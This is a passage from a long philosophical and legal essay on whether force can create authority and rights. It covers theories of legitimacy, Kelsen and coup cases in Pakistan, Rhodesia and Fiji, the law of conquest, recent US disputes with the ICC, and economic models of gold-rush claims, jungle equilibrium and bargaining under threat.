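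This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the colonel's competence gives him a right to rule. On Simmons's view, a government that seized power by force may do so much good that people ought to support it, and still have no right to command any of them.

The best reply starts by pointing out that the comparison with insurance overlooks the effect on other people. Declining a policy does not affect the company's customers, but a woman who ignores the water limit and keeps using the reservoir takes water that her neighbours need. Kant argued more generally that people who live side by side cannot respect one another's rights without a common law, and so have a duty to accept one.

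Simmons thinks Kant's conclusion is too strong, because states can survive without making everyone a member, and a person who stays out can still respect other people's rights and help the needy privately. But he allows an exception where accepting membership in a state is the only way to fulfil some other duty. The same reasoning should apply to a single order. The woman has a duty not to take more than her share of the water, and while people follow the colonel's limit, she can fulfil this duty only by observing it too. She must therefore observe it even though she never consented to his rule. She must follow his limit and not a foreign government's because no foreign government's limit affects her neighbours' taps.

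The reply works well for water and traffic, but less well for taxes. The two hundred litres have to come from the shared reservoir, whereas tax money might do more good abroad. A defender of the colonel could say that the woman should help pay for the pumps she uses. But then, as Simmons would point out, her duty comes from the benefits she takes, and a hermit with his own spring would owe nothing.

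Even where the reply works, it does not give the colonel an *exclusive* right. If the people of one valley set up a committee that shares out the water just as fairly and reliably, he cannot complain that they have taken something of his. He may be justified in stopping someone who drains the reservoir, but so might anyone else. Simmons says even the government of the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone may restrain a rapist, but that this did nothing to make the regime legitimate.

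Simmons is right that a ruler does not gain a right over particular people just by being useful. But he makes people who never consented sound freer to ignore such a ruler's orders than they often are.

### A government that nobody obeys

A president who won a fair election now broadcasts from a foreign capital, though nobody has lawfully removed her. She announces that each household may use only 150 litres of water a day, and nobody at home takes any notice. Does she still have authority?

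On Anscombe's principle, the president has a right to what her task requires, but at the moment she cannot protect anyone or settle disputes. She may have an excellent claim to do the job, but it is hard to see how the job could give her a right to obedience that would not help her do it. Finnis treats general compliance as normally necessary for authority, so he would presumably say that she has lost hers for now, at least over water. But he suggests as a rule of thumb that people should sometimes obey someone whom most others will ignore, if reasonable people with the common good in mind would think they ought to consent. A secret order to civil servants to burn the list of opposition members before the colonel finds it might pass this test.

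Raz's theory gives a similar result for a different reason. Following the president's water limit when nobody else does would not help anyone act better on the reasons they already have. But on a question that requires no coordination, such as whether obeying one of the colonel's orders would make a soldier a war criminal, the president might still be the best guide available, and a soldier might do well to follow her.

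Simmons would ask whether the people had freely consented to the state a government in exile represents. If they had, the state could keep its right to rule them even when war or disaster prevented them from supporting it. He thinks it quite natural to call such a state legitimate but unsupported. However, he thinks no existing state has obtained the consent of even most of its subjects. If he is right, real governments in exile seldom had much legitimacy even before they went into exile.

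One objection is that the president could have authority without power, just as the owner of a stolen bicycle still owns it although she cannot ride it. But a bicycle is for its owner's benefit, whereas authority is supposed to benefit the people under it. A closer comparison is with a surgeon whom an impostor has locked out of the operating theatre. If the impostor is competent and the operation has begun, the nurses should pass him the instruments he asks for and not follow instructions the surgeon shouts through the door, since she cannot see the patient. Yet it is still her operating theatre, and he should let her back in as soon as it is safe.

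The president likewise keeps a claim to her office, and her voters keep a claim that their votes should count. Neither claim depends on power. But she cannot create a duty to use 150 litres of water by announcing it, because that depends on other people following her.

A government can also keep this ability in one place after losing it in another. After Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the Norwegian government escaped to London. It could no longer run the schools in Oslo, but it took control of about a thousand Norwegian merchant ships outside German reach. The captains ignored broadcasts from occupied Norway telling them to sail home or to neutral ports. The government in London could so organise convoys, and a captain who received its sailing orders had the same kind of reason to follow them as the crews had for following the bus driver.

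## How law turns successful force into legal title

When a colonel takes power in a coup and a landlord asks a court the next morning to enforce a lease, the judges have to decide whether the law of the country is still the old constitution or whatever the colonel has decreed. If they apply the decree, as real judges often have, and officials carry out their judgments, the colonel has created legal rights by force.

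### Kelsen on revolutions

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) explained how a crime can become the foundation of a legal system. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he argued that a law is valid because a higher law authorises it. A parking fine is valid because a by-law provides for it, the by-law because a statute lets the town make by-laws, and the statute because parliament passed it as the constitution requires. The chain eventually reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. Kelsen thought that anyone who treats the fine as legally binding must be assuming that people ought to do as that constitution prescribes, an assumption he called the basic norm.

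Lawyers could make the same assumption about a constitution that somebody wrote at home, but they don't, because nobody follows it. Kelsen held that a legal order is valid only if it is by and large effective, meaning that people mostly obey its rules or officials mostly enforce them. A country therefore still has a law against stealing cars even if some people steal them. He insisted that effectiveness is a condition of validity and not the reason for it. Similarly, heirs inherit only once the person who wrote the will has died, but they inherit because of the will.

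Kelsen gave the example of rebels who try to replace a monarchy with a republic by force. If they succeed and people start obeying them, lawyers have to treat the republic's constitution as the valid one. The old law against murder continues, but only because the republic has adopted it. If the rebels fail, the same actions are treason under the king's law.

Spinoza said much the same about treason, but Kelsen was discussing only legal validity, which he kept strictly separate from morality. A jurist who calls the republic's laws valid is not praising them. Kelsen accepted that an anarchist could refuse to assume the basic norm and see only force in the courts.

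### Two coups in Pakistan

Pakistan's Supreme Court applied this theory in *State v. Dosso* (1958). A council of elders had convicted Dosso of murder under a 1901 colonial regulation that let such councils try some cases in place of the ordinary courts. The High Court held that this violated the guarantee of equality before the law in Pakistan's 1956 constitution, and the government appealed. Then, on 7 October 1958, President Iskander Mirza annulled the constitution, declared martial law and put General Ayub Khan in charge of it.

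On 27 October, Chief Justice Muhammad Munir cited Kelsen and held that a successful coup is a recognised legal method of changing a constitution. Mirza's coup had succeeded, so the 1956 constitution and its guarantee of equality no longer existed, and Dosso's conviction stood. That same night, Ayub Khan forced Mirza out of office, which by Munir's reasoning would also be lawful if it succeeded.

Munir declared the coup effective only twenty days after it, when a ruling from the country's highest court could still affect whether officials and citizens accepted the new regime. He treated its success as a fact he had merely observed, although his judgment contributed to it. Kelsen's theory did not require this ruling, because it describes what lawyers assume once a new order is working, not what judges should do to help establish one.

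The court reversed its position in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab* (1972). In 1969 Ayub Khan had handed power to General Yahya Khan, who threw out another constitution and ruled by martial law. Yahya fell in December 1971 after losing the war in which Bangladesh became independent. The next government used one of Yahya's martial law regulations to detain the politician Malik Ghulam Jilani. Jilani's daughter Asma, later famous as the human rights lawyer Asma Jahangir, challenged his detention.

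Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman held that *Dosso* was wrong because Munir had mistaken a theory about law for a legal rule. The court called Yahya Khan a usurper and declared the detention illegal. But cancelling everything done under him would have thrown the country into chaos, so the court condoned some acts, including those a lawful government could have taken and those needed to run the state day to day. It stressed that this did not make his rule legitimate.

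The court called Yahya Khan a usurper only after he had lost power, when it was much safer to do so. When General Zia-ul-Haq seized power in 1977, the court again rejected *Dosso* but upheld his coup on grounds of necessity. A cynic could fairly say that the court changed its reasoning from case to case but never ruled against a general who was still in power.

### Rhodesia

In *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke*, two sets of judges disagreed about the same regime. On 11 November 1965, Ian Smith's government, representing Rhodesia's white minority, declared independence from Britain. The British Parliament responded by passing an act that made Smith's new laws void. Daniel Madzimbamuto, an African nationalist, was already in detention under emergency powers. When those powers ran out, Smith's government made new ones and kept him locked up. His wife Stella took the minister of justice, Desmond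 Lardner-Burke, to court.

Rhodesia's highest court held in January 1968 that Smith's government was in effective control and could therefore do whatever its lawful predecessor could have done. Stella Madzimbamuto, whose husband was being detained, appealed to the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British colonies. In July it ruled that the detention was illegal. Lord Reid, writing for the majority, did not disagree with the result in *Dosso*, because nobody in Pakistan had been trying to restore the old order. Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia, so in his view Smith's success was not yet settled. Lord Pearce dissented, arguing that courts could uphold a usurper's acts that were necessary for ordinary, orderly government and did not help the usurpation.

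The ruling did not free Madzimbamuto. Rhodesian judges declined to follow it, and in September they declared Smith's government fully lawful. Two of their colleagues resigned over the new order. Kelsen's theory cannot settle whether they were right to resign. Once Smith's laws were effective, a judge could correctly report that they were valid in Rhodesia, but she still had to decide whether to stay on the bench and enforce them.

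Some later courts have required more than obedience. After a coup in Fiji in 2000, Chandrika Prasad, a farmer driven from his home by the violence, argued that the 1997 constitution was still in force. In 2001 the Court of Appeal agreed, because the new rulers had not shown that people accepted them rather than merely tolerated them. The government gave way and held an election. But in 2009 the same court ruled against the government that had followed another coup, and the next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges.

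### Two maxims

International law uses a Latin maxim from each side of this argument. *Ex factis jus oritur* means that law arises from facts, and *ex injuria jus non oritur* means that no right arises from a wrong. Taken without limits, they contradict each other, since a successful coup is both a fact and a wrong.

The first maxim decided most of a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica in 1923. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and ruled for about two years. A later government cancelled his contracts, some of them with British companies. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had really governed, however it had come to power. Britain itself had never recognised it. Taft said that such refusals count for less when they express disapproval of how a government began and not doubt that it is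 in control. (One of the companies, a bank, lost anyway, because it knew that Tinoco wanted its money for his own use abroad.)

The second maxim was more important in the case of Namibia, which South Africa went on ruling after the United Nations ended its mandate in 1966. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's presence was illegal and that other states must not recognise it. But the court made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would hurt the people of Namibia. South Africa was also responsible for what it did there, since a state's responsibility depends on its control of a territory, not on its legal title to it.

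So the two maxims can apply to the same regime. For example, if South African officials married a couple in Windhoek in 1970, the marriage was valid, but it gave South Africa no right to Namibia.

### The right of conquest

For centuries, international law let a victorious state gain title to land by force. The victor had to annex the land after destroying the enemy state or get the enemy to cede it in a peace treaty; occupying it during the war was not enough. Locke had argued that conquest gives no right to most of a defeated people's land, but states largely ignored him.

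The US Supreme Court stated the doctrine in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). One side had inherited a claim to land that the Piankeshaw people sold to private buyers in 1775, and the other had bought land from the United States. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the second, writing that conquest gives a title "which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny", whatever private individuals may think of the original justice of the claim. This limit applied to the conqueror's courts and would not have prevented a Piankeshaw court from denying the title.

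The old rule had a practical defence. Both sides in a war usually claim to have a just cause, and no court had authority to decide between them. If title had depended on just cause, borders across Europe would have been open to dispute. But the rule also let a state take land simply because it wanted it, and treaties signed under military force were valid. In 1848, for example, Mexico ceded California and much other territory while an American army occupied its capital.

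States dismantled this right in stages. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, they renounced war as an instrument of national policy. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any situation created by breaking the pact, a policy that became known as the Stimson doctrine. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) went further by forbidding members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, though the Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states must not recognise territory gained by force as legally acquired. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawful force, so Hobbes's weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear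 would no longer have to keep it.

Refusing to recognise a conquest can have a legal effect even though it does not drive out the conqueror. The United States and many other countries refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Soviet police went on arresting people there, but Estonian diplomats continued to represent their country in New York, and in 1991 the Baltic governments could say that they were restoring old states rather than founding new ones.

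### How often states still try

In *The Internationalists* (2017), the American legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro counted conquests, in which one state took another's territory by force. Between 1816 and 1928 there was about one every ten months, and the average state had a 1.33 percent chance of losing territory in a given year. From 1948 onwards there was about one every four years, and the chance fell to 0.17 percent. Hathaway and Shapiro attribute much of the decline to law. Nuclear weapons, trade and American power may also have contributed, and the figures alone cannot separate these causes.

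The political scientist Dan Altman thinks such figures overstate the decline. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he counts attempts as well as successes, and includes small places that earlier studies missed. He counts an attempt when a state's forces seized another state's territory and intended to keep it. Attempts to conquer whole countries have become very rare, but seizures of small areas have continued. States now tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, hoping nobody will fight over them. Altman concludes that states hold back mainly because they fear starting wars, not because they respect borders as such. His earlier paper, *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory.

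Russia took Crimea in 2014 with hardly a shot fired, much as Altman describes. In 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine and announced that it had annexed four more regions. The General Assembly rejected the annexation by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

### Annexation and force in 2025 and 2026

The United States voted with the majority in 2022, but in February 2025 it voted with Russia against a resolution that called for a just peace and reaffirmed Ukraine's borders. The resolution passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. An American draft peace plan that November proposed recognising Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as "de facto" Russian. Read strictly, this would acknowledge that Russia controls them without granting it title, but it is an odd provision for a treaty, because Russia's control does not depend on anyone agreeing to it.

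Morocco took most of Western Sahara from 1975 onwards, when Spain withdrew, although the International Court of Justice had just found that Morocco had no sovereignty there. In October 2025, fifty years after the seizure began, the UN Security Council moved towards accepting it by saying that genuine autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty could be a most feasible solution.

The European Court of Human Rights took a firmer line in July 2025, when it held Russia responsible for killings and torture in parts of Ukraine that Russian forces controlled. Russia's control gave it legal duties in that territory but no title to it, as was the case with South Africa's control of Namibia.

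American officials defended some of their uses of force in terms similar to the Athenian envoys'. In January 2026, while the United States was threatening to take Greenland from Denmark, Stephen Miller, now the White House chief of staff, said that force and power govern the world. *Might makes wrong* (Beauchamp, 2026) quotes him as calling these "the iron laws of the world since the beginning of time". Miller's claim, like the envoys' law of nature, describes how states behave. President Trump came closer to claiming a right in September, when he celebrated the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and an oil agreement that followed. *Marco Rubio is No Statesman* (Duffy, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations, "To the victor belong the spoils." If the raid was unlawful and Venezuela signed because of it, the Vienna Convention's rule would make the agreement void.

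Maduro's capture also brings the conflict between the two maxims into American courts. In 1990, men working for the United States kidnapped a Mexican doctor, Humberto Álvarez Machaín, and flew him to Texas. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the kidnapping did not prevent an American court from trying him, so jurisdiction could arise from a wrong. The following year, Britain's highest court said that English judges should refuse to try a man if the authorities had ignored extradition law to bring him into the country.

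The administration did offer a legal argument for the war against Iran. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the American attack pre-emptive self-defence, a claim that an article summarised on Just Security's *Marco Rubio* page rejects as not credible. Even a bad argument of this kind confirms the rule against using force, because, as the International Court of Justice observed in 1986, a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception accepts that the rule exists.

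### "Men with swords"

Rubio made no such concession in a speech to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, on 13 November 2026. The U.S. Department of State's *Secretary Rubio Delivers Remarks at the National Lawyers Convention* (2026) records his complaint that critics had invoked international law against nearly every major foreign policy decision of the administration. He then attacked the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Israel National News' *Rubio warns ICC* (2026) quotes him warning its officials that if they were "foolish enough to try to enforce their paper decrees on Americans", the answer would probably be the Roman general Pompey's: "Stop quoting laws to men with swords." Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, repeated the line the next day.

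In 82 BC, during a civil war, Pompey took control of Sicily. According to Plutarch's *Life of Pompey*, the people of Messana refused to appear before his tribunal because, they said, an old Roman law put them outside its jurisdiction. Pompey replied, "Cease quoting laws to us that have swords girt about us!" (trans. Bernadotte Perrin). In its dispute with the International Criminal Court, the United States denies the court's jurisdiction, as Messana did, and threatens to respond with force, as Pompey did.

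Messana's argument is the better of the two. Rubio objected that the court could jail Americans under laws they had never consented to and did not control. The United States signed the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, but never ratified it. In a July article in the *Wall Street Journal*, which Just Security quotes and answers, he had imagined American soldiers and police officers on trial before "judges from random countries". Like Simmons's complaint about the insurance company, this objection has nothing to do with strength.

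Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can try a foreigner for crimes committed in a member state. A French court can already try an American who kills someone in Paris, whether or not he consents to French law. Lawyers disagree about whether France may pass that power to an international court against America's wishes. If it may not, Bhutan, a far weaker state that has also not joined the court, has the same protection as the United States. If it may, American force could prevent a trial, but the court would still have the right to hold one.

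Rubio's threat is a prediction about enforcement, the kind Holmes's bad man would want from his lawyer, and it is probably accurate. Since 2002, an American law has authorised the president to use all necessary means to free Americans the court detains.

Duffy, a retired navy captain and one of Rubio's critics, replied that having power "does not confer unlimited authority to use it", and accused Rubio of hypocrisy. As a senator, Rubio had insisted that China comply with an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. Rubio could answer that China had ratified the treaty under which that tribunal sat, whereas the United States never ratified the Rome Statute. This defends his argument about consent well, but not his line about swords, which China could use to justify its own conduct towards the Philippines.

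David Crane, the first chief prosecutor of the UN-backed court for Sierra Leone, argued in Jurist's *‘Stop Quoting Laws to Men With Swords’* (2026) that the message breaks with America's own history. At Nuremberg in 1945, the American prosecutor Robert Jackson called the trial of the Nazi leaders "one of the most significant tributes that Power has ever paid to Reason". The defendants had not consented to that court. Its judges traced its authority partly to Germany's unconditional surrender, so victory helped give them jurisdiction. But victory did not determine whom they convicted, and they acquitted three of the defendants.

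Some conservatives objected too. Nicastro (2026), in *Laws and Men with Swords*, granted that Rubio's picture of law as a weapon in a struggle between elites has some merit, but only as a description. Puri (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Pompey Quote Undermines America’s Commitment to the Rule of Law*, thought the line easier to defend from Rubio, who was disputing a foreign court's authority, than from Hegseth, who runs a military subject to American law. The same chapter of Plutarch contains an example Hegseth could have used, in which Pompey hears that his soldiers are misbehaving on the march, puts seals on their swords, and punishes anyone who breaks a seal.

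Beauchamp objected on practical grounds that force had not got the administration what it wanted in Iran, Canada or elsewhere. He added that Pompey himself died when he went to the Egyptian king expecting shelter and the king's agents stabbed him as he left his boat. This resembles the Melians' warning that Athens might one day need the protection of justice. The practical objection is worth heeding, but it would not apply if the force had worked.

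The administration also has means other than military force. Its latest sanctions, designed to stifle the International Criminal Court, will take effect in April 2027 unless the court's supporters reach an agreement with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Rubio assails international court in speech to conservative legal group* (2026). Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) reports growing signs that members are preparing to change the Rome Statute to meet American demands. Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under George W. Bush, thinks an imperfect court is better than none. In *The ICC has real flaws*, he objects that Rubio offers no alternative for prosecuting atrocities that would otherwise go unpunished.

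If the members give in to sanctions and amend the treaty, Americans could gain a legal immunity that they could not have gained by claiming that power puts them above the law. The Vienna Convention voids treaties that a state obtains by unlawful force, but the states that drafted it declined to extend the rule to economic pressure. An amendment that members adopted to escape sanctions would therefore probably be valid.

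### The band goes to court

Suppose the country's supreme court now confirms the band's title to the well. The band's guards become private security, and it can sell the water, borrow against it and call the police when a villager trespasses by climbing over the wall. The band could not have made these changes with spears alone, because it needed judges whom other people obey.

The court could instead have done what the Pakistani court did in 1972 and upheld what people needed to rely on without approving of how the band came to be there. A farmer who had paid the band for water would then owe nothing more for it, and the grandchildren could keep their houses, but the well would go back to the village.

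Even after the ruling, a member of parliament could propose a law to return the well. The band's lawyer would correctly tell her that his clients own it, but that is why she needs a new law. To persuade her to drop the bill, he would have to appeal to the grandchildren's thirst, the money they have spent on the pump, or the harm of unsettling old titles, and she could answer with what happened on the night of the raid.

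## Rights as terms of a bargain between unequal powers

The villagers and the band might make a deal about the water. Some economists and philosophers think that rights are like the terms of such a deal. On this view, people have the rights that parties of their strength would agree on, because each party expects to do better by keeping the agreement than by fighting. The weak usually get something, since even a weak opponent can do damage in a fight, but how much they get depends on how much damage they can do.

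### Dividing the gold fields

In *Might Makes Rights* (1981), the American economist John Umbeck argued that every division of property rests on people's ability to use force. People who have agreed on a division can always go back to fighting, so the agreement will last only if it gives each person at least as much as he could get by force.

Suppose two miners want a stretch of river that holds 100 ounces of gold, and a fight would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 ounces. If they are evenly matched, each can expect 50 ounces from fighting, minus the 10 it costs him, so they will keep the peace under any division that gives each of them at least 40. If one man would win seven fights out of ten, he can expect 60 ounces from fighting after costs, and his rival can expect 20. A peaceful division then has to give the stronger man between 60 and 80 ounces, so his strength affects his share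 even though nobody fights.

In *The California Gold Rush* (1977), Umbeck had already studied a place where people divided land without a government's help. In January 1848 a carpenter found gold at a sawmill in California, nine days before Mexico ceded the territory to the United States. The American military governor, Colonel Mason, soon abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining land and put nothing in their place. He could not have enforced new rules anyway, because his soldiers earned seven dollars a month and kept deserting to dig for gold.

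Nearly 10,000 people mined that year on land that none of them owned. Almost all carried guns, but Mason reported very little crime. When a place became crowded, they moved upstream. In 1849 tens of thousands more arrived, good ground ran short, and miners began holding meetings to divide it into claims.

Umbeck collected nearly 200 of the resulting agreements, all of which the miners had adopted by majority vote. They typically limited the size of a claim and required its holder to keep working it. At Jackass Gulch a claim could be no more than 100 feet square, and a miner lost it if he left it for five days without a good excuse while there was enough water to work it. As long as he kept the rules, the other miners would help him drive off intruders, and one notice on a claim described the local law as "backed up by shotgun amendments".

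He explained majority rule in terms of force. If the miners were about equally good at shooting each other, the larger side would win a fight, so a vote produced the same result without bloodshed. His theory also implies that equally dangerous men should get claims of equal value, and therefore smaller claims on richer ground. The rules of the Kelsey district fit this fairly well. They allowed a miner 9,000 square feet of ground that others had already worked, but only 5,000 in a newly discovered ravine.

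His most striking case comes from a river bar where the first arrivals had taken large claims. Newcomers soon far outnumbered them, called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. According to a miner who was there, the first arrivals could not resist.

### Force or fairness

The same meeting also let the miners choose claims in the order they had arrived, which force does not explain so well. When the claims ran out, "a great crowd of disappointed ones" got nothing. They could have called another meeting and cut the claims to twenty feet. Perhaps twenty feet of river was not worth a quarrel, or perhaps they thought that arriving first counted for something. The Kelsey rules gave an extra claim to anyone who discovered new ground, although finding gold did not make a miner better able to hold a claim by force.

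Force alone also doesn't explain why miners so often chose equal shares, because even two equally strong miners would keep the peace with a 60–40 split as well as with a 50–50 one. Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, think the miners' shared ideas about equality, respect for property and reward for work gave them rules they were willing to defend. McDowell (2024), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, puts less weight on culture, suggesting from a comparison of several gold rushes that individual claims generally emerge wherever a lot of gold lies near the surface and one man can reach it cheaply.

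Historians also disagree about how secure the claims were. McDowell agrees with Umbeck that the miners were remarkably law-abiding, but says that the earliest claims were barely more than rights of use. In *Order Without Law*, Karen Clay and Gavin Wright argue that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation. They add in a later paper, *Gold Rush Legacy* (2011), that jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim. Much of this jumping was legal, since the codes opened a claim to others once its holder stopped working it. In *The Wild West Is Wild*, Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier studied mineral discoveries across the United States and found more homicides per head where the discovery came before formal institutions, so widespread gun ownership evidently did not guarantee peace.

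Where there was order, it seems to have depended partly on beliefs about right. An earlier article by McDowell, *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines*, argues that miners left each other's claims alone because they expected the holders to stand up for their rights under the local code. Fear of a fight deterred them, but they knew from the code who was likely to fight for what. A man who would risk his life for forty feet of river because it was *his* might not do so for the next forty feet. His power to keep others out therefore depended partly on a rule, so the rule cannot be just a record of the power he had without it.

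Umbeck's title sounds more shocking than his thesis because he uses "right" in an unusual sense. For him, a man has a right to land if he can expect his decisions about it to prevail. *Economic Property Rights* explains that this usage is common among economists, who distinguish legal and natural rights to a thing from a person's expected ability to benefit from it. In Umbeck's sense, a thief who is sure to keep a stolen horse has a right to it. That may help to predict whether he will feed the horse well, but it does not show that the owner no longer has a complaint against him.

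Umbeck also treats the gold fields as land that belonged to nobody, although people had lived there for thousands of years. Soon after the discovery, John Sutter, who owned the sawmill, promised the local Indians 200 dollars' worth of goods a year if they would respect his property, so he apparently thought their agreement worth having. The miners who followed him mostly paid the Indians nothing, and the state later compensated miners for the cost of fighting them. Between 1846 and 1870, disease, hunger and killing reduced the Native population of California from perhaps 150,000 to about 30,000. The miners' meetings gave a miner a share because he could shoot, and gave none to people the miners could drive away, which fits the Athenian envoys' remark that right is in question only between equals in power.

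### Equilibrium in the jungle

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) modeled what would happen if power were as unequal as possible. Everyone in the model is ranked by strength, and everyone knows the ranking. A stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without a fight or any loss. The only limit on what the strong take is how much each person can consume.

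An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if nobody wants anything that is lying unused or that someone weaker has. Suppose there are 10 units of food. Anna, the strongest, can eat 6 units, Ben can eat 5, and Clara, the weakest, can eat 4. Anna takes 6, Ben takes the remaining 4, and Clara gets nothing. This is an equilibrium because Anna is full, Ben cannot take anything from Anna, and Clara cannot take anything from anyone.

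Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under certain conditions, a jungle has exactly one equilibrium and it is efficient. Economists call an allocation efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The division of 6, 4 and 0 passes this test, since Clara can eat only if Anna or Ben eats less. But so do many other divisions:

| Anna, Ben, Clara | Is it a jungle equilibrium? | Is it efficient? |
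|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 5, 5, 0 | No, because Anna takes another unit from Ben | Yes |
| 3, 3, 4 | No, because Anna and Ben take Clara's food | Yes |
| 6, 3, 0, with one unit left to rot | No, because Ben takes the unused unit | No |

The proof assumes that people always want more of every good until they reach their limit, that they prefer a mixture of goods to an extreme, and that their limits are suitably smooth. If people could consume without limit, Anna would take everything. The basic model also forbids alliances, so Ben and Clara cannot join forces against Anna, although Hobbes would have expected them to.

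Later work showed that these conditions matter. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, imagine a strong man without shoes who has two weaker neighbours, one with a left shoe and the other with a right shoe. If he can rob only one person at a time, neither theft would benefit him, so the shoes stay apart, useless to everyone. Letting him rob both neighbours at once solves that problem, but some others remain. He might keep a spare left shoe that he cannot use but a weaker person could, and then only a gift would restore efficiency.

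Sometimes an outcome can be improved only by a trade, not by a gift. Suppose there is one bottle of red wine and one of white. A strong man can drink one bottle and does not care which, while his weaker neighbour would like half of each. If the strong man takes all the red, only swapping half of it for half the white would help the neighbour without making the strong man worse off. Houba and colleagues conclude that coercion alone does not make the jungle efficient.

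### Why efficiency is no title

Even where the jungle is efficient, its efficiency gives Anna no right to her six units. If the ranking were reversed, Clara would take four units, Ben would take five and Anna would get the last one, which would also be efficient. Since every ranking of strength in this example leads to an efficient result, efficiency cannot be a reason to accept one ranking over another.

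The test also ignores where the food came from. Suppose Clara grew all ten units, and Anna and Ben took them. Returning even one unit would make Anna or Ben worse off, so in the economists' sense, the division after the theft is efficient and giving food back is not an improvement.

In his own conclusion to the article, Rubinstein said he was not recommending the jungle. When he lectures on it, he asks the audience to imagine being first-year students at the University of the Jungle, where their professor praises coercion with the theorems that other professors use to praise markets. A market's results depend on who owned what at the start, just as the jungle's depend on who was strong. If the original owners got their wealth unfairly, trading it efficiently does not make the result fair.

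The obvious reply is that markets encourage people to produce things, whereas Clara will stop growing food if Anna and Ben always eat it. Rubinstein answers that the jungle encourages people to become strong, which is useful if invaders come, but that would do little to help Clara. The incentive to produce is an advantage of markets that the basic model leaves out, though it does not show that any particular owner deserves what he has.

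A later article, *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız 2021), describes a society in which people must justify their use of power. If several workers want the same office, for example, a worker can claim it only by showing that she ranks above the others by some accepted standard, such as seniority or education. If several workers can do this by different standards, the strongest of them gets the office.

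The result depends on which standards people accept. If they accept only strict seniority, the most senior worker chooses first and strength makes no difference. If strength is itself an accepted standard, the result is the same as in the ordinary jungle. With other sets of standards, the offices may go to people who would all be happy to swap, or no assignment may be stable. So a bully who wants to rule this jungle has to persuade people that strength is a good reason, or find another standard that favours him. The model takes the accepted standards as given rather than deriving them from strength.

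### How threats change a bargain

Clara gets nothing in the jungle because Anna and Ben need nothing from her. In most conflicts, each side can gain from the other's cooperation, so they have something to bargain about.

Suppose the band and the villagers could draw 100 buckets of water a day from the well if they worked together and kept it in good repair. Each side's fallback position is what it would get without an agreement. In a case like this, many bargaining theorists would accept a simple rule that gives each side its fallback plus half of whatever is left.

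Before the raid, the two groups quarrelled at the well and wasted so much water that each got only 20 buckets. An agreement would produce 60 more, and splitting those equally would give each side 50 in total.

Then the band seizes the well. Without an agreement, it can now draw 60 buckets a day, and the villagers get none. An agreement would produce 40 more buckets, split evenly, so the band would get 80 and the villagers 20. The well can produce no more than before, and the villagers would do just as much work. The raid has moved 30 buckets a day from them to the band by changing what each side would get if the talks failed.

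The villagers would be sensible to sign, because 20 buckets are better than none. The band could truthfully say that the agreement benefits everyone. But it benefits the villagers only compared with what happens if the talks fail, and the band has made that outcome worse for them than the earlier quarrel over the well. Hobbes and Locke disagreed about whether such a signature would be binding.

Under this rule, each side gets half the total plus half the difference between its fallback and the other side's. A side can therefore gain by making a threat, even one that would hurt it to carry out. Suppose that before the raid the band had threatened to foul the water, which would cut its own fallback from 20 to 10 and the villagers' from 20 to 0. The band would then get 55 buckets and the villagers 45, instead of 50 each. The threat works as long as it would hurt the villagers more than the band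 and the villagers believe the band would carry it out.

The mathematician John Nash analysed bargaining with threats in 1953. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, use his approach to connect the jungle with trade. In their model, a stronger person can first seize some of a weaker person's goods, and the two then bargain over what to exchange. Coercion is a threat that sets the starting point of the bargain. They conclude that trade rarely begins from the ordinary jungle allocation, because the strong person chooses a starting point that will improve the final deal. Making the weaker person desperate may do this better than taking the goods the strong person would most like to keep if the talks failed.

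### The trumpeter and the pianist

The English philosopher R. B. Braithwaite thought this kind of mathematics could help people decide what was fair. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he described two neighbors, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. They are free to play only during the same hour each evening, and each can hear the other through the wall.

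Each man would most like to play alone, and his second choice is for the other to play alone. Of the two remaining outcomes, Luke prefers silence to both instruments at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse. Braithwaite calculated from the strength of these preferences that Matthew should play on 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke on the other 17.

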